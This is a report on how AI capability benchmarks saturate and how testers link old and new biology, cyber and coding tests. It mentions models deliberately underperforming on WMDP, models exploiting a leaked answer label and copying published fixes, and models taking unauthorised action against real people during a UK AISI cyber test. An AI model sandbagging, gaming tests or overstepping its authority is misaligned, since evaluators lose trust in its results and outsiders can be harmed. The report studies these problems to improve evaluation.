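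Old questions need checking before they become anchors, because wrong answer keys are concentrated among the questions that models still miss. If 10 of a test's 200 questions have a wrong key, they make up 5% of the test but could be 20% of the 50 questions that models still miss. The usual statistical checks can find many of them. Choosing anchors because the newest model did well on them exaggerates its progress, since some of its successes were luck. Testers can avoid this by choosing the anchors with one group of models and measuring the trend with another.

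Question-level records can also show whether a model has changed. This matters because a model that took two tests can link them only if it was the same model both times. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They could predict the models' performance from 1–3% of more than 5,000 questions. The paper also describes using the method to tell when a developer had altered a model without announcing it.

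Models can also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI told its models to underperform on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would look like a weaker model's score on a chart of averages. A model that misses easy questions while solving hard ones stands out in question-level results, but one that deliberately missed only the hardest questions would not.

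A question may also measure something other than what its benchmark is supposed to measure. In a question-level analysis, Ai2, an AI research institute, found that WMDP scores were more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. When Ai2 counted a refusal or a failure to give the dangerous knowledge as the desired response, which is one way to score WMDP, models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower. A chart of those scores could therefore show safety getting worse when the models had only become better at reasoning.

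Outsiders can rarely analyze developers' biology tests this way. Epoch AI found that the publicly described benchmarks in use had all saturated rapidly, and that the methods and results of most other biology tests were often very opaque. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports had room for improvement, although each included useful details the others lacked. Developers have good reasons to keep dangerous questions secret, but they could still publish a table of passes and failures by question number.

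### Capability in the way a model solves an easy question

A question that every good model solves may still provide some information if testers keep the transcripts, which record how each model reached its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this idea in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It included no dual-use biology benchmark, so its results apply to biology only by analogy.

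The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each half-year, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references and called a question saturated if the three strongest references all answered it correctly. This rule is simple but somewhat noisy. If each of the three has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and tries it once, the rule will label the question saturated about half the time.

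They then tried to predict the abilities of the next half-year's models using only transcripts of saturated questions that those models had answered correctly. They checked the predictions against the models' abilities on the remaining, harder questions. They estimated those abilities with an item response model that kept each question's difficulty fixed across half-years, so results from different periods were on the same scale.

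The most accurate method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two models' transcripts. The researchers used the reference models to convert these comparisons into ability estimates, which had a mean squared error of 0.26 across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026. The other methods scored each transcript separately, converted its text into numbers that represent its meaning, or measured simple properties such as its length. Their errors ranged from 0.86 to 1.01, and none was significantly better than a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

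Pairwise judging had 5.3 times less squared error than the baseline, which means the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability. The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed every new model would have the average ability of the previous six months' models. Extending the recent trend would probably have beaten it too. The study therefore shows that solved questions still contain information about capability, but this comparison doesn't show how much they add to what a forecaster already knows.

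The method is less accurate when testers can't see a model's reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. In cybersecurity, removing the model's tool use had a similar effect. Developers of closed models often withhold the full reasoning, so the researchers relied mainly on models with downloadable weights for the periods with reasoning models.

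Pairwise judging also failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods the researchers tested in mathematics and science. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in early 2025, and judging calibrated on the models of late 2024 underestimated them. This is a serious limitation for tracking danger, because testers most need a warning when a new kind of model appears. Transcripts could help testers rank similar models while a new benchmark is being built, but testers would still need the new benchmark.

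### Sixteen questions instead of thousands

Testers often leave old models out of a new benchmark because of the cost. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, show how much of that cost testers can avoid by choosing questions well. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, then used most of the models to estimate the questions' properties and the rest to test their method.

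After each answer, the adaptive method updates its estimate of the model's abilities and picks the question that should most improve its predictions. Questions get harder if the model keeps succeeding and easier if it keeps failing. The statistical model represents each AI model as having one general ability and several narrower ones, so a single answer can improve the predictions for many tasks.

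After 16 questions, the method predicted models' scores on 112 tasks they had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Using 128 questions brought the error below 6 points. Since eight times as many questions helped so little, most of the remaining error probably comes from other sources, such as skills specific to one task and random variation in the scores.

Questions also differ in cost. One about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much to run as one about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues took cost into account in choosing questions, they needed 22,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 141,000 to reach an error of 7 points. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would reduce the cost from $1.41 to $0.22.

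At those prices, testers can afford to include old models in a question-and-answer test. The method also suits old models relatively well, because its main analysis excluded reasoning models, and most models from before 2025 were not reasoning models. But testers still need access to the old models, and the method saves money only after someone has collected a large set of answers. Krumdick and colleagues needed about 7 million answers before they could choose 16 questions well. A developer with a new biology test and results from two or three models can't use this method to estimate how hard the questions are.

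An error of 7 points is also large for linking two tests. In the example in the first section, an error of that size in one model's score made later progress look 20% faster. Short adaptive tests are therefore better for filling gaps in a broad index than for determining the position of a new test.

Choosing questions for their low cost could also exclude the most realistic tests of dangerous capabilities, which are usually long and expensive. Sixteen cheap questions can predict a model's ability in biology only to the extent that this ability follows from the model's other abilities, so they could miss a model that its developer had trained specially for biology.

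### OpenAI's biology tests from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, lists four biology tests, all on practical laboratory knowledge. One tests virology troubleshooting, another tests whether models can correct mistakes in published protocols, a third covers knowledge people usually gain only through experience, and the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, uses unpublished procedures. OpenAI still reported all four for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so they form the longest OpenAI series covered here.

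GPT-6 Astra refused some of the questions, and its scores depend heavily on how testers count these refusals. OpenAI publishes one score that counts them as failures and another that counts them as successes, which it treats as a cautious upper limit. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out. The middle column below applies that rule to OpenAI's figures:

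| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes | Expert score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 60% | 63% | 31% |
| Published protocols | 41% | 43% | 45% | 54% |
| Knowledge from experience | 63% | 86% | 90% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48% | 57% | 63% | 36% |

On the test of knowledge from experience, GPT-6 Astra scores below the expert score under the first rule and above it under the other two. PISA faced the same choice over questions that pupils had not answered. But for AI models, refusals distort the trend because developers train newer models to refuse more. If refusals count as successes, a more cautious model looks more capable. GPT-6 Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to this safety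 training. Running a version trained not to refuse would give a much cleaner comparison.

OpenAI warned in July that the last two tests in the table might be nearly saturated, and it is now considering retiring them. Saturation would be a little surprising for TroubleshootingBench, where the score is at most 63%. The problem may instead be what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The questions that models still get wrong might be hard, or their marking might be faulty. OpenAI could check this using its records for each question, and any sound questions that still separated models could serve as anchors.

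OpenAI also tests biological design, the ability that it associates with helping experts create new threats. By September 2026 it had three such tests. It kept one, retired two and added three, and it reported the retired tests a final time. In the table below, GPT-6 Astra's score is the better of two where OpenAI tested both the standard version and one trained not to refuse:

| Design test | Status | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning level |
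|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral packaging | Kept | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | New | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Virus–host interaction | New | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Viral evolution (lower is better) | New | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Protein binding | Retired | 7.6% | 0.0% | 30% |
| DNA design | Retired | 13.7% | 11.3% | 90% |

OpenAI retired the tests because of faults in what they measured, although the tests were far from saturated. In the protein-binding test, models had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, but were not told that there was only one. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". With that information, a model could score about 20% by guessing, two-thirds of the way to OpenAI's warning level. In the DNA test, another AI program judged the designs, so over time OpenAI could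 no longer have told whether a model was improving at biology or merely learning to copy that program's mistakes.

OpenAI ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on at least two of the new tests, which gives the new series a second point. Two models have therefore taken both old and new tests, the minimum for estimating a line that relates old scores to new ones. But GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on both retired tests and better on these two new ones, so higher old scores would predict lower new ones. These results therefore can't be used to put the old and new tests on one scale. Half of the gain on the protein-function test is also uncertain, because the version of GPT-6 Astra trained not to refuse scored only 0.35.

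OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch, which further weakens the comparison. The viral-packaging test, which stayed in use through the change, provides the simplest comparison, and the two models' scores on it are practically equal.

The set of tests changed again within two months. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, list all four current design tests and three of the four laboratory tests. The test of knowledge from experience is missing, and a test called "Biorisk knowledge" is listed. TroubleshootingBench remains, despite OpenAI's doubts about it.

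In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) added a category of "additional informational assessments" alongside the tests for its capability thresholds. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three new exploratory tests from the card. In Bio-Probe, models estimate how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench tests whether models can develop new methods for computational biology, with separate grades for accuracy and novelty. The third test, from Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet set the level of performance on this test that would cause concern.

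These tests are closer to research than the older quizzes, but they are a weak basis for a trend so far. With only 21 results, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points if each forecast were marked right or wrong. Bio-Probe's questions will also lose their value once the academics publish their results and developers train models on them. A model trained before publication could still take the test fairly, so OpenAI can extend the series back in time by testing its older models, for as long as it keeps them.

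SecureBio ran some of the same tests on successive models, so its results are a useful check on the trend during 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes record scores on three of SecureBio's benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra then set a record on the virology test but did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of human-pathogen knowledge (65.9% against 66.5%). It improved more at carrying out a whole project. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct increase in biological capability.

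These results and the nearly unchanged viral-packaging score suggest that biological ability rose unevenly between July and November 2026, with no sudden jump. They aren't enough to estimate a rate of growth, because the longest series reflects refusals as well as ability and most of the design tests are too new.

SecureBio has also begun to run the virology test alongside its second version, before the first saturates. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the first version and 57.7% on the second, so the two seem about equally hard for a model of its ability. SecureBio would need results from weaker and stronger models on both versions to show that, as models improve, scores rise equally fast on each.

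## Cyber-attack tests and their replacements

Since 2024, tests of hacking ability have moved from isolated puzzles to known flaws in real software, and then to attacks on whole simulated networks. The tasks became harder with each move, but the type of task and the unit of score also changed. This makes scores from successive cyber tests harder to join into one series than METR's scores, because METR kept about 100 tasks unchanged when it updated its tests in January 2026 and placed all tasks on one scale.

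### Isolated puzzles

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the usual example of the first kind. It contains 40 puzzles from four professional-level hacking competitions. Each puzzle hides a string of text behind a security weakness, and a model's score is the share of puzzles in which it finds the string.

The first human team to solve each puzzle had taken from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without help, none of the eight models in the study solved a puzzle that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues expected the benchmark to stay relevant "for years to come" because the models had so much room to improve. US AISI (2024), the American government's testing body at the time, used it to test OpenAI's o1 that December.

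Cybench stopped distinguishing the best models after 18 months. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an average success rate of 93% on a single attempt, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5, and called the benchmark saturated. With 30 attempts at each puzzle, Opus 4.6 solved them all. The number of attempts matters a lot, because a model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts.

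Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every puzzle on every attempt. Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models, as the newsletter writer kenhuangus reports.

Anthropic also reported higher scores for the older models in April than in February. Opus 4.5 rose from 79% to 89% and Opus 4.6 from 93% to 100%, according to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card (*Section 3*). Anthropic used 37 of the 40 puzzles in February and 35 in April. Leaving out two puzzles that Opus 4.5 had never solved would have raised its score only to about 84%. Unless the two selections differed by more than two puzzles, something else probably changed too, such as the prompts or tools. The 79% from February and the 100% from April therefore come from slightly different versions of the test.

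### Known flaws in real software

The next kind of test uses flaws that people have already found in real programs. CyberGym has 1,507 such tasks, and a model's score is the share of flaws it reproduces. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 66.6% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. With so many tasks, the random error in that 16.5-point gap is only about 1.5 points, so CyberGym clearly separated two models that Cybench could not.

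Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression", a line quoted in *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. That was true of Cybench but premature for CyberGym, where the model still failed a third of the tasks.

Developers have since moved towards tests, such as ExploitBench, of whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic highlights ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other tests, but not Cybench or CyberGym, in the summary of its late-summer card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

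### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat, then with puzzles, and now also with simulated networks called cyber ranges. UK AISI added the ranges because, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, even expert-level puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

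UK AISI's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI usually reports the average number of steps completed, although *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the range by nine milestones. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

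In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. About three months earlier, no model had completed that range.

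UK AISI has not retired it, but had already warned in April that undefended ranges would soon fail to distinguish between the best models. It plans to add active defenders, as RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends. This would again change what the test measures, since a model would have to cope with opponents as well as finish the steps.

### Why a new unit is harder to link than harder items

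Harder Cybench puzzles would still have measured puzzle-solving, but a cyber range also requires a model to carry out a plan over hours and recover from its mistakes. An item response model can put both tests on one scale only if success on both depends on the same ability.

Results from July 2026 suggest that it doesn't, at least not fully. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares two Chinese models that anyone can download with earlier closed models, first on short, self-contained tasks much like Cybench's puzzles and then on The Last Ones:

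| Open model | Closed model it matches on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. An analyst who linked the two tests using only Anthropic's models would therefore have overestimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the range. The smaller computing budget on the short tasks doesn't seem to explain the mismatch, because each open model still matched the same closed model when UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and used more tasks.

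UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. When a model stalls, UK AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. An analyst who wants to link the range results to those from the short tasks needs to know which, because the short tasks mostly measure hacking skill.

The steps of a range also have to be completed in order, whereas a model that misses question 12 of a quiz can still answer question 13. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its score doesn't show how well it could do the other 21 steps. Cooling Tower involves attacking industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment.

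The rate of completed attacks can also rise much faster than the underlying skill. If a model had a 96% chance of success at each of 32 steps, it would finish the whole attack 27% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. A chart of completed attacks would show the rate almost doubling after a gain of two percentage points per step. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the same effect would appear.

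Human working time, the unit METR uses, could in theory provide a common scale for puzzles and ranges. The Last Ones, a range, would measure 20 hours on this scale, compared with 12 hours for the longest task in UK AISI's set of short tasks. But two ranges provide only two data points, too few to check whether long ranges are as hard for models as their human times imply.

### The UK AI Security Institute's published trend

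UK AISI does publish a cyber trend in human time, and it avoids this problem by leaving out the ranges. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the length of task that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, a figure that also appeared in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The length grows by a factor of 2.8 a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

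All of this depends on the short tasks. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. The number of models is also small, although the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

The trend therefore uses only short puzzles, not ranges, but the set of puzzles may have changed over time. By July it had 96 tasks, and UK AISI used only 70 of them in its comparison of open and closed models "to enable historical comparisons". Those 70 serve as anchor items, but only 8 of them are at expert level, where the newest models are most likely to differ. UK AISI doesn't specify in the May post whether its November and February estimates used the same tasks and covered the same period, so outsiders can't tell how much of the apparent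 acceleration came from the models.

UK AISI also kept the computing budget at 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps results comparable, as NAEP's unchanged booklets did, but results at this budget have become a poor guide to what models can do. Working with the testing company Irregular, UK AISI found that models released since about November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

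In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the budget to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase equals 13 months of progress at the February rate, and it comes entirely from a change in elicitation. The larger budget also makes the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

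Neither token budget gives the true rate. The smaller one cuts off long tasks first, since these need the most tokens, so it lowers the newest models' results most. With the larger one, the tasks are too short to measure the best models fully. Their 14-hour horizon is longer than the longest task listed in May, so that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. A useful series would report results under both budgets for every model, old and new.

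Outside research gives some support for the general pace. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). The study used a similar budget of 2 million tokens, so it probably understates the newest models' capabilities in the same way.

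The published trend stops where the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above the February trend line, but Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt. UK AISI could not say whether the two models marked a new, faster trend. As of late October, its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, included no newer version of the trend.

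In July, UK AISI was running seven models on both an existing range and a new, harder one to link scores on the two. It stopped on 28 July after some of the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online, as its *Incident Report* (2026) describes.

### July's warnings and the American deadline

Complaints about the public tests were widespread by then. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin said the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin had concluded that these benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Irregular had released a replacement in late June, and Wiz and Vals AI were working on others.

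Slater's account is evidence that a determined team can exhaust the public tests, but not that ordinary models had done so by 2025. Armadin used additional training and human expertise, and it sells automated security testing. Opus 4.6 still failed a third of CyberGym's tasks in February 2026. The broader claim that these tests last months instead of years fits the histories of Cybench and The Last Ones.

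The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, gave US agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the text in the Federal Register (2026). A separate voluntary framework was to set out how companies would give the government early access to their models.

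On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The quoted statement doesn't mention the benchmark. The next day, companies travelled to Washington to review what Forlini calls the current draft (*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

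Classified questions are less likely to leak into training data, so the agencies could reuse them as anchors for years. But outsiders can't link a classified scale to Cybench, CyberGym or the British ranges, and they can't check whether a change in results came from the models or from a revision of the test.

Public series may also have less American data to draw on. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) mentions reports that CAISI, whose cyber trend connects old and new benchmarks, had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Some results still came out, including a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

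### Whether to drop the old puzzles

The argument for dropping the puzzles is that they no longer help measure how dangerous a model is. Slater says current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals", which is far from showing whether a model could do harm in a real environment. A security team can't tell from a 100% score on Cybench whether a model could take over a company network, and another perfect score from the next model won't help. Testers could also spend their limited time and money on defended ranges instead.

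The argument against a clean break between old and new tests is that it hides how fast the danger grew. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview's gain among the largest it has seen, but in Anthropic's April figures both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 score 100% on Cybench. The newer tests show the gain, but to judge whether it was larger than the gains of 2025, an analyst also needs the 2025 models' results on those tests.

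Both arguments can be right because they concern different models. Running the newest model on Cybench provides little information, but running older models on Cybench's replacements provides earlier results to compare with the new scores. CAISI follows this approach by treating Cybench as a historical benchmark, which is easy to do while the older models are still available.

Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 provide some of the necessary overlap, since all three have taken both Cybench and The Last Ones. Their February Cybench scores of 60%, 79% and 93% are spread widely enough to estimate a rough line relating the two tests. However, all three models come from one developer, and such a line fails badly for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which comes from another. The estimate also depends on using the February scores, because Opus 4.6 scores 100% in the April figures, which puts no upper limit on its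 ability and leaves only two usable points.

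## Coding benchmarks withdrawn because of faulty questions

Cybench stopped being useful because models solved all of it, but OpenAI gave up two coding benchmarks within five months mainly because many of their tasks were faulty. Forecasters and companies follow such benchmarks partly because a model that can write software on its own could also take over some AI research work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the first of the two as part of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, which counted autonomous software engineering as a key component of one risk level.

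SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. Hidden tests, taken from the original programmers' fix, then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

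### Two audits

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks (about 82) had serious faults. The tests often required details that the task description left out. In one task, they required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that gave the function another name would fail. Another task came from a fix for three bugs but described only one of them.

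Answers had also leaked, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks.

The next day, a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged developers not to switch to the benchmark. The post reported an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, which found that many tests barely checked the required feature. One set of tests required a wrong answer because it came from code that contained a bug.

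Before recommending Pro, OpenAI checked it for leaked answers and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. It did not publish an audit of the tasks themselves until July, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher with the final say judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and the count was 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts could be too low. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

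### How faulty tasks change past scores

Once models saturate a benchmark, new scores on it are uninformative, but an earlier model's score of 50% is still valid if the test was sound. Faulty tasks distort the old scores as well, and they distort high scores more than low ones.

Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's tasks cannot be passed fairly, so the highest fair score is 70%. A model that scores 65% has then solved 93% of what was attainable. With a slope of 1, the item response curve becomes

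score = ceiling / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

and the model's ability is 2.6 units above the test's difficulty. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would get only 0.6. The table repeats the calculation for other scores, and for the ceilings implied by OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks:

| Score | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 72.6% (200 broken) | Ceiling 70% | Ceiling 65.9% (249 broken) |
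|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 65% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

An increase in score from 35% to 65% is a gain of 1.2 units if the ceiling is 100% and 2.6 units if it is 70%, so ignoring the faulty questions would hide about half of the progress. But this correction is unreliable near the ceiling. The estimated ability of the model that scored 65% is twice as high under one of OpenAI's two counts as under the other.

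The 70% ceiling can't be a hard limit either, since the best model had already scored 80.3%. The "broken" tasks include those with tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers thought was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. Some models also cheated. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

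When some faults lower a benchmark's scores and others raise them, the scores can become nearly impossible to interpret over time. If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the highest achievable score was 83.6%, and the six-month rise from 74.9% to 80.9% was a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, instead of the 0.35 that the raw scores suggest. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included information about the later fix. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the entire rise. The models may therefore have improved much faster than the raw scores suggest, or hardly at all.

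### Re-scoring old results

An analyst can remove the faulty tasks and recalculate every model's score on the rest instead of assuming a ceiling. This requires results for each task, which SWE-bench's maintainers publish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* includes a table of 134 systems' results on all 500 tasks, already fitted with a Rasch model.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to search 168 benchmarks for faults. Removing the tasks the agent flagged raised the average score on Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. The agent found serious faults in 14.1% of coding tasks and 42.2% of tasks from safety and alignment benchmarks, which often use other AI models as judges. Experts fully agreed with only 73% of a sample of its serious findings, so these shares are probably somewhat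 high, but they suggest that the problem is worse outside coding.

Re-scoring can also introduce bias. The February audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that reject correct solutions but was unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect ones. Removing only the tests that reject correct solutions raises every score.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for incorrect patches that SWE-bench had counted as successes. They took patches that coding systems had submitted to the SWE-bench archive, wrote extra tests with the help of a language model, and repaired the software that reads the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, they found 169 such patches, which affected 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries. They didn't have to run any of the coding systems again, so testers can correct the scores of models that developers have since withdrawn, as long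 as someone has kept the patches.

Transcripts of models' work are useful because some faults in a benchmark appear only when a strong model reaches them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read the logs of agents on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could pass by a shortcut. Weaker agents had not got far enough to expose these problems. They object to what they call "retire-and-replace", and although the best agent scored 100% on a corrected version of the benchmark, they kept using it to compare agents' cost and reliability.

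Re-scoring an old test may still leave it too imprecise to separate systems with similar scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, recalculated the top 30 Verified scores using only the 209 tasks that still separated the top 20 systems. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but they still could not statistically distinguish any system from its neighbour in the ranking. They also doubt that faults explain most of the failures on tasks that none of the best systems solve. Human annotators had estimated that a third of those tasks would take more than an hour, and that none of the tasks solved by every top-ten system would take more than four hours.

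Ending the series altogether, as OpenAI did, makes sense for new models. Removing faulty tasks doesn't correct for models having trained on answers to the others, and nobody knows exactly which answers each model trained on. For older models, however, ending the series discards results that analysts could still correct. It would be better to stop testing new models on the benchmark and publish corrected scores for the old ones next to the originals. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) similarly recommends an audit trail for every leaderboard, with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

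Analysts would still need to know which scaffold each system used. In Liu and colleagues' data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on Verified vary by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", says Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks and upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026. Its newer scores may therefore not be comparable with its older ones.

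### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues, who include one of SWE-bench Pro's original makers, released a repaired version of the benchmark. They removed 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391. They never rewrote an instruction to match a wrong test. When they corrected an instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original wrote a solution from the new text, and they kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

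The best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solves 87.2%. The repaired test was therefore almost saturated from the start, but faults in the old test had hidden this. On 51 hard tasks picked from the 642, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these tasks don't separate the top four systems.

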